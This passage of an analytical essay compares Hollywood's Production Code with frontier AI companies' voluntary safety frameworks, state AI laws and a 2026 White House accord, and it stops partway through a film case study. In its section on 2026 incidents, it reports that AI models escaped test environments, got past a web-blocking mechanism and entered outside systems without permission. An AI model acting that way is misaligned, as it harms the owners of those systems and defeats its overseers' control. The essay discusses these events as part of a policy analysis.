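# What the Hollywood Production Code teaches about voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

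## What the Production Code and AI safety frameworks are

The Motion Picture Production Code, or Hays Code, was the American film industry's own set of rules on what films could show. The major studios adopted it in 1930 and dropped it in 1968. It was never a law. The studios' trade association owned the text and, from 1934, also ran an office that could hold back films violating it.

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023.

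The Production Code and AI safety frameworks are both forms of self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes its own rules and enforces them itself, if anyone does. The companies wrote these rules while legislators were debating rules of their own. The Code's history is complete and the frameworks are only three years old, so Hollywood's experience may suggest how long such promises last and what happens to their content over time.

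### Hollywood's rules and the offices that applied them

In the 1920s a few companies, including Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Paramount and Fox, dominated American film. In 1922, after a series of scandals and with censorship bills before many state legislatures, the studios formed the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA). They hired Will H. Hays, then Postmaster General and a former head of the Republican National Committee, to lead it for $100,000 a year. His job was mostly political. He was expected to repair the industry's reputation and prevent censorship. Hays led the association until 1945, when it became the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA).

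The association had tried to set rules before the Code. In 1924 Hays circulated recommendations called "the Formula", and in 1927 the association adopted a list of eleven subjects to avoid and twenty-six to handle with care. The 1930 Code also gave reasons for its rules. Martin Quigley, a Catholic layman who edited a film trade paper, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted it, and studio heads accepted it after some revisions. It had a short part on general moral principles and a longer one on particular subjects.

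Two offices applied these rules, one after the other. Hays set up the Studio Relations Committee (SRC) in 1927. Its staff read plots and scripts and advised the studios on changes, but could not require them. In 1934 the association replaced the SRC with the Production Code Administration (PCA), under Joseph Breen, who had worked in public relations. PCA staff reviewed scripts and finished films, and granted or refused a Seal of Approval. From July 1934 member companies could not release a film without the seal.

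| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1922 | The studios form the MPPDA and hire Will Hays |
| 1927 | The MPPDA adopts its list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls"; Hays sets up the SRC |
| 1930 | The MPPDA adopts the Production Code |
| 1934 | The PCA replaces the SRC, and the seal becomes a condition of release |
| 1948 | The Supreme Court rules against the major studios in an antitrust case, which leads them to give up their theatres |
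| 1952 | The Supreme Court extends the constitutional protection of free speech to films |
| 1956 | The MPAA loosens the Code in its first large revision |
| 1966 | The MPAA replaces the Code with a shorter and more general text |
| 1968 | The MPAA drops the Code and introduces age ratings |

The Code lasted thirty-eight years, but its force varied over that time. For the first four years it was advice. Then it was a condition of release, and by the 1960s the association was enforcing very little of it. Any estimate of how long a voluntary commitment lasts therefore depends on whether it counts the years in which the text existed or only those in which it changed what the companies did.

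### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks are built from conditional promises. The company names something a model might become able to do, such as help with biological weapons, and commits to the steps it will take if a model can do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, and only Cohere's does not list biological weapons among its risks. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

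The company first describes the danger precisely enough to test for it. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, because a university library also gives some help. So the company writes a threat model, a plausible path from what the AI model can do to a catastrophe. To write it, the company considers who the attacker is, what they lack, and whether the AI model could supply it.

A company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole process of engineering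 or making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. For "High", OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If the baseline moved, a company could argue every year that its new model added little to what last year's model already offered.

Then the company tests the model. Biologists write questions an attacker would need answered, and compare the model's replies with those of experts. In an uplift trial, testers give novices access to the model and measure how much it helps them. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and also tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen. Tests like these can understate what a model can do, for instance if the testers prompt it badly or if it refuses questions it could answer. Seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they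 test it.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, or restricting who has access.

Last comes the decision on release. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company undertakes not to deploy a model at the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At Critical it also requires safeguards while the model is still under development, whatever the plans for release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove. (The institute is a nonprofit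 that has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety.)

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. By July 2026 it was treating all three models in its new GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. It released them with safeguards adapted to each, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold, in this case for cyberattacks. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released that model too, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

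A company can still release a model that crosses a "Critical" threshold, but it must take further measures first. The company decides when it has done enough, which makes outside checking hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

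### One shared text, twelve separate ones

The twelve companies in METR's December 2025 count are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Most of them published their frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write them. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai and urged Mistral to publish one. It also found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers that had not signed at Seoul.

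The best recent count is twelve frameworks, and they differ a good deal. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine contain capability thresholds in METR's sense, and eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. Cohere's is mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Even when two companies name the same danger, they set different thresholds for it. For example, a model might help a skilled, well-funded group produce a known and very dangerous pathogen in quantity but be of little use to beginners. In the versions METR compared, this matches one of the scenarios Meta lists as potentially catastrophic, but it seems to fall outside both of OpenAI's thresholds, since "High" is about novices and "Critical" is about new threats or a process with no human in it.

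Hollywood studios in the association shared one code, at least on paper, and after 1934 the same office read all their scripts. Each AI company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can revise the document when it likes. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, having revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the May update.

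AI companies also sign joint texts, such as the Seoul commitments. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development in December 2026. But the Seoul text left each company to write its own framework, and those separate documents contain the thresholds that apply to a particular release.

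AI companies do not yet have a common office. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. If it opens, it will be the closest thing in AI to Hays's association, though it is unclear whether it will resemble the SRC or the PCA.

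The frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary, although Anthropic (2026) still uses that word for its policy. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance document for that law. New York and Illinois have approved similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with the industry's own commitments. The largest developers must therefore have a framework, at least in those states, but they still largely decide where to set the thresholds, and in that respect the comparison with a self-written code holds.

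### Earlier uses of the comparison

Peter Isackson brought the Hays Code into the AI debate in September 2026, in a two-part essay for the online magazine Fair Observer. In *Is Anthropic Drafting AI's "Hays Code?" — Part 1*, Isackson (2026) sets out to challenge the behaviourist psychology on which, in his view, AI ethicists rely, and to redesign the relationship between people and AI. For *Is Anthropic Drafting AI's "Hays Code?" — Part 2*, he questioned Claude about Anthropic's use of the word "reward". The "code" in his title therefore seems to be the set of norms by which a company shapes its model's behaviour, rather than the company commitments that the title suggests.

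Comparing the Production Code to the norms for a chatbot's output is also fair, and in one respect closer, because both govern what the audience sees on the screen. A safety framework governs what the company does, such as when it must test a model, what safeguards it must put in place, and when it should hold a model back. The Code and the frameworks are similar as institutions, and would be even if their rules had no subject in common.

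Others have made similar comparisons. *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* (Kaufman, 2026) treats the 1968 film ratings as a precedent, but for AI ratings in the film industry. An article in City Journal draws on law professor Aram Gavoor's history of self-regulation, in which companies govern themselves partly to avoid state intervention. It urges AI companies to cooperate while they still can, but warns that they may be too used to competing.

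### What one past case can show

A case like the Code can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depended on, but not how likely the same thing is to happen again.

For years the PCA kept films without a seal out of most American theatres, though no statute required it to. Competing companies can therefore submit to a common reviewer before release without a law compelling them. The system worked in large part because of who owned the theatres, which raises the question of whether anything in the AI industry could have a similar effect. But we can't conclude that the AI companies' frameworks will last a generation because Hollywood's system did, or that they must collapse because the Code did.

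The Code is a single case, and people remember it because it lasted. Hollywood's earlier attempts are less famous. The studios formed an association in 1916, but it did little to clean up films. The Formula of 1924 was only a recommendation, nobody could enforce the list of 1927, and the Code itself had no effective enforcement until 1934. One success in five attempts does not give a probability of success, because each attempt grew out of the failure of the last, under the same companies and often the same people.

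## Writing rules to prevent regulation

Hollywood kept returning to self-regulation because it had already experienced government censorship. When the studios hired Hays in 1922, several states and dozens of cities were cutting and banning films, and the Supreme Court had allowed them to. The AI companies made their first joint promises in 2023, when no American law aimed at frontier AI was in force. Both industries were trying to influence legislators, but Hollywood had a much better idea of how much a law would hurt it.

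### The censors Hollywood already had

Chicago passed the first American film censorship ordinance in 1907. It let the police chief watch every film and decide whether theatres could show it. Other cities followed after the ordinance survived a court challenge in 1909. Pennsylvania passed the first state law in 1911, and Ohio, Kansas and Maryland had their own censorship boards by 1916.

The industry first tried cooperating with a private reviewer. In 1909 a New York reform group set up the National Board of Censorship, whose volunteers watched films before release. By September 1914 the board claimed to have reviewed 7,576 films and objected to about 6% of them, forcing the withdrawal of 53 and obtaining cuts in 401 others. This did not satisfy supporters of public censorship, and states kept creating censorship boards.

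The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, challenged Ohio's law, which let the state's board approve only films of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". Mutual argued that the law violated the free speech guarantee in Ohio's constitution, burdened interstate trade and gave the censors a standard too vague to apply. In 1915 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that showing films was "a business, pure and simple" and not part of the press. He also thought films could do special harm because they were so attractive and their audiences included children.

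After *Mutual Film*, a state could require companies to get permission before showing a film, a form of control that American law had long rejected for newspapers. The studios could still lobby against a censorship bill, but they had little hope of defeating it in court once it passed. The ruling stood until 1952.

Each board had its own standards. A print that satisfied Ohio might need cuts in Pennsylvania, where the censors objected even to scenes of a woman making baby clothes. The fees were small (Ohio charged a dollar a reel), but distributors also had to cut prints, keep track of which version could go where, and sometimes withhold a film from a state. Sound made cutting harder in the late 1920s. Many early talking pictures played their sound from a separate disc, so a cut in the film put the voices out of sync with the picture.

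In 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 100 censorship bills. The studios' association of the time responded with the "Thirteen Points", a list of subjects its members should avoid. New York, the largest market in the country, created a censorship board that year anyway. The association could not punish a company that ignored the list, so legislators had little reason to rely on it.

In September 1921 the police arrested Roscoe "Fatty" Arbuckle, one of the best-paid comedians in film, over the death of the actress Virginia Rappe. Two juries failed to agree and a third acquitted him. On 1 February 1922, during the second trial, someone shot and killed the director William Desmond Taylor, and the police never solved the case. The two scandals made it easier to argue that people in Hollywood could not be trusted to decide what the public saw, although neither concerned the content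 of films.

### Hays's first rules

Professional baseball had recently given the studios one model for responding to scandal. After players took money to lose the 1919 World Series, the team owners hired a federal judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, as commissioner and gave him sweeping powers. The studios paid Hays to play a similar public role, but he had far less power over them. In April 1922, six days after Arbuckle's acquittal, he announced that Arbuckle's films would be withdrawn. He lifted the ban that December.

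Hays won his first large political victory without a code. Massachusetts had passed a film censorship law, and its opponents forced a referendum on it in November 1922. Hays's association campaigned hard against the law, and voters rejected it by more than two to one. This victory makes it difficult to credit the later codes with holding off censorship, since the industry was also lobbying and advertising against censorship throughout.

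Studios were buying the rights to popular novels and plays whose plots would offend the censorship boards. Under the Formula of 1924, Hays asked studios to send the association a summary before filming such a work, so that it could warn them. The procedure did not cover stories written for the screen.

The committee that drew up the 1927 list, led by Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer's head of production, Irving Thalberg, used the association's records of what the censor boards were cutting. The "Don'ts" included profanity, nudity, the drug trade, childbirth, ridicule of the clergy and sexual relationships between black and white people. The "Be Carefuls" included safe-cracking, hangings, sympathy for criminals and "excessive or lustful kissing". The list was partly a forecast of what the boards would cut, so a studio that followed it could expect to lose fewer scenes in Ohio or Pennsylvania, whether or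 not its own staff found the material objectionable.

That October the industry adopted the list again, at a conference held by the Federal Trade Commission. The commission was also in dispute with the studios over block booking, the practice of making a theatre rent a whole group of films to get the few it wanted. Theatre owners disliked block booking for commercial reasons, but they also told reformers that it forced them to show indecent films. A moral complaint about a film could therefore become an argument against how the studios made their money.

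Bills in Congress covered both complaints:

- In the mid-1920s Representative William Upshaw of Georgia proposed a federal commission to license films, and a House committee held hearings on the idea in 1926.
- Senator Smith Brookhart of Iowa attacked block booking in a bill of 1928.
- Representative Grant Hudson of Michigan proposed a federal commission in early 1930, shortly before the association adopted the Production Code.
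- Representative Wright Patman of Texas tried again a few years later.
- Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia got a bill against block booking through the Senate in 1938 and 1939, but the House did not pass it.

None of these bills became law. But legislators kept introducing them after the Code was in place, so the Code did not permanently remove the threat of regulation.

### When a code is worth its cost

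The studios' reasoning fits a simple model. Suppose a law would cost the industry an amount *L*. Without a code, the chance of that law is *p₀*. With a code it falls to *p₁*, and the code itself costs *c*. The industry is better off with the code if

*c* + *p₁L* < *p₀L*, or equivalently *c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*)*L*.

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is 60. A code that costs 20 and cuts the chance to 20% brings the expected total to 40 (20 for the code and 20 for the remaining risk), so the industry adopts it. Years later, the chance of a law without any code falls to 10%. The expected cost of doing nothing is now 10, and the code still costs 20. The industry drops the code because it would cost more than it could save, even if it removed all the remaining risk.

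These numbers are invented, and no studio head did this calculation. If the model is right, an industry's willingness to restrain itself should rise and fall with the threat of regulation, even if nobody's opinion of the restraint changes.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed a fuller version in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want regulation must first spend time and money informing themselves, joining groups and lobbying. Companies can therefore prevent a law by restraining themselves just enough that organising is no longer worth the trouble. This restraint can be weaker than the law would have been, because the public also takes into account the effort and expense of fighting for a law. They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut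 their releases more where the threat grew.

Hollywood had another reason to adopt a code, which applied even if the code changed no legislator's mind. Films that avoided what censors usually cut also did better in the states that already had censorship boards. If this saved the industry 5, the net cost of the code would be 15 rather than 20.

The calculation is different for a single company. Imagine five equal studios, each of which would bear 20 of the law's cost and 4 of the code's. If all five follow the code, each has an expected cost of 4 + (20% × 20) = 8, against 12 with no code. Now suppose one studio quietly ignores the code, and this raises the chance of a law from 20% to 28%. That studio's expected cost falls to 5.6, because it saves the 4 and bears only a fifth of the extra risk. Every studio has the same temptation, although all five do worse if they all ignore the code. An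 industry can therefore have good reason to want a code that each of its members has good reason to break, which is roughly the position Hollywood was in until 1934.

### AI promises made before the laws

The American AI companies made their first joint promises after a series of White House meetings. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the government's announcement, President Biden and the vice president called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. A later meeting on cybersecurity took place at the companies' request. In July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could do and to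 develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

The companies that signed the 2023 AI commitments said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Hollywood's rules had no similar provision. The studios wanted their code to make a law unnecessary, while the AI companies at least presented their commitments as a stopgap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, whereas no studio head of the 1920s was asking Congress to license filmmaking.

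The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could see who missed the deadline. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a rush of announcements, with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all publishing frameworks around that time.

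Wildeford sees voluntary safety commitments as an early stage of law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before the American aviation regulator turned many of them into rules, and he expects AI to follow the same path. One company tries a practice, others copy it, and governments learn which parts work and eventually require them. Even before then, the practice can have legal force, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers use can become the standard for the rest.

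On this account, a successful voluntary commitment leads to a law, whereas in the model of Maxwell and his co-authors it prevents one. Both cannot be the usual outcome, and when a company makes a promise, it could lead to either.

Wildeford also gives reasons to doubt the aviation comparison. A company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025 with its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition tempts each developer to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The aviation industry learned from crashes over decades, while a serious AI failure might leave little chance to learn. The last point seems the strongest, since Hollywood could survive bad films while it worked out its rules.

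### What the first laws make binding

California came close to a stricter law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers and let the state sue them over serious harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously favored it after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which relies mostly on public disclosure.

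In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. In the European Union, the AI Act already imposed duties on the makers of the largest models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they meet those duties. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

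| Rules | What they make binding | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. | Its thresholds and safeguards, which it can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons |
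| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act requires makers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | Whether to sign the Code, and much of what counts as an acceptable level of risk |

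The two state laws enforce whatever the company has written, so a company that writes a strict framework gives the state more ways to penalise it than one that writes a loose framework. An ambitious promise carries little risk under a purely voluntary system until someone has to keep it, but legal enforcement gives the company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

### The incidents of 2026 and the White House Accord

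In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures during tests. In one, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model had first got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

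These incidents were closer to the companies' business than Arbuckle's arrest was to film-making. They involved the products themselves, in a setting where the companies were supposed to have the most control, and the safeguards that failed were ones the companies had chosen.

In mid-September, just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading developer could in theory slow down immediately. But each was competing with the others, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose ground to China. The companies' proposals therefore depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation. The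 companies themselves were acknowledging the same problem the five studios had faced.

Instead, on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" has no technical meaning here; *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that it is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

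The fullest version of the text is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
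2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Wheeler (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Deutscher adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

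The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, in Mascellino's account, said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories, however, wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg also used the words "a start" and described the accord as something the whole industry could agree on.

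The September text had no deadlines. In early December, after meeting the government's AI task force, the six companies accepted the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The audit has no deadline, so a company can meet every deadline before it is audited.

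### How far the parallel holds

The simple model, in which companies make promises to avoid a law, does not easily explain why they signed the accord. The administration that would have had to propose a federal law opposed one. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

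One answer is that the promise required little of the companies. If the chance of a costly law is only 10%, as in the earlier example, a code costing 20 is not worth adopting, but a code costing 2 that halves the chance lowers the expected total cost from 10 to 7. A weak threat can still lead companies to regulate themselves if the rules require little beyond what they already do. Signing the accord may also have helped the companies with state legislators, customers, investors and whoever wins the next presidential election, though the public record does not show which of them mattered most.

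The companies have also wanted different laws at different times. OpenAI asked for federal licensing in 2023 and opposed California's bill in 2024. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield developers from state AI laws in return for their voluntary cooperation. That August it urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a voluntary commitment would substitute for a state law, much as Hays would have wanted. Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans tried to pass in Congress in 2025. The Senate rejected the ban, and Common Dreams reports that a later House bill proposed a temporary one.

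If the model allows for more than one kind of law, it can account for a company that asks for one. In the original case, doing nothing costs the company 60 and the code reduces that to 40. If a mild law costing 30 would remove any chance of the severe one, the company should support the mild law. It does better still if the law also binds competitors who would otherwise ignore the code, or replaces fifty sets of state rules with one. Support for SB 53 and for federal override can therefore come from the same calculation, and neither is much evidence of how seriously a company takes the risks.

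Some film companies had reasoned this way too. Around 1916 a few, including Paramount, were ready to accept a federal film commission because they hoped it would spare them the state censorship boards. By the time Hays arrived, the industry had turned firmly against federal censorship. Hollywood's united opposition to law therefore developed over time, and the AI companies' disagreements may not last either.

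The clearest difference is whether government or industry acted first. Thalberg's committee took its list from what public censors were already cutting. AI companies wrote their own frameworks before California's SB 53 required large developers to have them. Hollywood has one near match for this, in which the federal government gave legal backing to rules the companies had written themselves. In November 1933 the Roosevelt administration approved a code of fair competition for the film industry as part of its economic recovery programme. The code required the industry to maintain "right moral standards" and keep to the regulations it had made for that purpose.

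That federal backing lasted eighteen months, until the Supreme Court struck down the recovery programme's codes in May 1935. The studios kept enforcing the Production Code because by then they had their own enforcement office and penalty. If Congress overrode the state AI laws without replacing them, the frameworks would again depend on the companies alone, and the companies have no such office yet.

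## Rules without enforcement

From March 1930 to July 1934 the studios had a detailed code and an office to interpret it, but no reliable penalty for a studio that broke it. Historians disagree about how much the Code changed films in those years. The AI companies' promises raise the same question, and researchers have begun to measure how well the companies keep them.

### The text of 1930

The Code grew out of two drafts that had little in common. Irving Thalberg and a committee of producers wrote one. In *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, the film historian Richard Maltby traces the other to Chicago, where the association's lawyer wanted the Catholic archbishop's help in repealing the city's censorship ordinance. That campaign brought in Martin Quigley, who proposed a code that would explain the moral principles behind its rules and recruited Father Daniel Lord to write it.

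Lord thought films could become "the greatest natural force for the improvement of mankind". Thalberg wrote that films' only purpose was to entertain and that people exaggerated their moral influence. The two men had different audiences in mind. The big studios earned about 70% of their revenue in the theatres that showed films first, where audiences were mostly adults. Lord was worried about children, who mostly went to neighbourhood and small-town theatres.

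Jason Joy, a former Red Cross official who ran the SRC, spent January 1930 looking for a compromise. Quigley disliked the result and brought Lord to Los Angeles to present his own version to the producers on 10 February. The Code the association published on 31 March took its general principles from Lord, and its particular applications mostly expanded the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" of 1927. The association left Lord's reasons out of the published text.

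The Code had three general principles. Films should not lower viewers' moral standards, so the audience's sympathy should never be on the side of crime or sin. They should present "correct standards of life", subject to the needs of drama. And they should not ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it. The Code applied these principles under twelve headings, including crime, sex, dances, film titles and "repellent subjects".

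A strict reading of these principles would have ruled out much ordinary drama. The doctrine of compensating moral value made them workable by letting a film show wrongdoing if it also punished or condemned it, for example by ruining the adulterer or giving a decent character a speech against adultery. Thalberg's draft had offered this allowance for borderline cases, and Joy understood the doctrine in much the same way.

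Lord had seen the weakness in this, and warned in his reasons that a film can make sin so attractive that the audience forgets the condemnation at the end. A reviewer could easily check whether the guilty character had suffered by the end, but had no good way to check what the audience would remember. In *Safe in Hell* (1931), the heroine finally gives up her life to save her virtue. Maltby counts it among the films that stayed just within the letter of the Code while using the most provocative material the SRC would allow.

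### Exact and vague clauses

Three clauses in *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)* (Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, 1930) show how much depended on wording.

The Production Code banned any scene of childbirth, "in fact or in silhouette". Anyone who read the script could tell whether the film would break this rule. A studio that wanted the scene had to argue for an exception.

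The clause on bedrooms required only that they be treated with "good taste and delicacy". Nobody could prove that a studio had broken it, but a reviewer could cite it to ask for almost any change. In practice, the SRC interpreted such vague clauses using what it knew about public censors. Maltby (2003), in *More Sinned Against than Sinning*, points out that the British Board of Film Censors, not the Code, required the famous single beds of Hollywood's married couples.

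The Code's clause on adultery allowed it as "sometimes necessary plot material" but barred studios from treating it explicitly, justifying it or making it attractive. In 1932 Joy was unsure about films such as *Blonde Venus*, in which a woman's prostitution is a sacrifice for her child or her husband. He asked Hays whether a story violated the Code if it seemed to treat adultery as wrong in general but right in these circumstances, a question the text could not settle.

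Exact clauses therefore led to arguments about exceptions, and vague ones to arguments about meaning. The one advantage of vague wording is that a determined enforcer can apply it much more strictly without changing a word, as the SRC did in early 1933. But such wording is of little use to an enforcer who has to win every argument by persuasion.

### Why the Code bound so weakly

Joy had a small staff and about 500 films a year to review. At first the studios did not have to send him their scripts. Most did so routinely for a few months, and then cooperation became patchy. By October 1930 Warner Bros. was submitting neither scripts nor finished films. Maltby finds that studios cooperated more when they earned more from smaller theatres, which showed films later in their run and had audiences that were easier to offend.

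Joy could not order cuts, so he appealed to the studios' own interests. His best argument was that they would waste money filming scenes that the state boards would remove. In a letter of 28 September (Margaret Herrick Library, 1932), he told Darryl Zanuck, then head of production at Warner Bros., that a script was satisfactory under the Code but asked him to drop one scene anyway, because sex scenes unnecessary to the story were making it harder to defend the necessary ones to censors.

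If a studio refused a change, its appeal went to a "jury" of production heads from the member companies. A juror had some reason to be strict, since a scandalous film could bring trouble for every studio, but he also knew the same people might soon judge his own films. In March 1934 Fox appealed against cuts to its musical *Bottoms Up*. Variety (1934) reported that the jury, which included Emanuel Cohen of Paramount and Jack Warner, found a couple of numbers "a little warm" but released the film unchanged.

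As box office revenue fell during the Depression, studios needed quick returns from the big city theatres, where provocative films did well. After the association stopped production of gangster films in 1931, Joy observed that the studios had turned to sex as "the nearest thing at hand". In August 1932 Hays complained about this to Joseph Schenck, the head of United Artists. Schenck replied that the people still buying tickets had no interest in "namby-pamby subjects". He said producers would abandon the Code if the association tried to enforce it fully, even if every state then set up a censorship board.

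In terms of the earlier model, the code had become so burdensome that Schenck, at least while bargaining, was prepared to accept the law that the code was meant to prevent.

### A Farewell to Arms

Paramount's film of Ernest Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* went through every part of this system. An American ambulance driver in the Italian army falls in love with a nurse during the First World War. She becomes pregnant, he deserts to find her, and she dies after giving birth to a stillborn child. The story included sex outside marriage, a sympathetic deserter and a climactic childbirth scene, which the Code banned outright.

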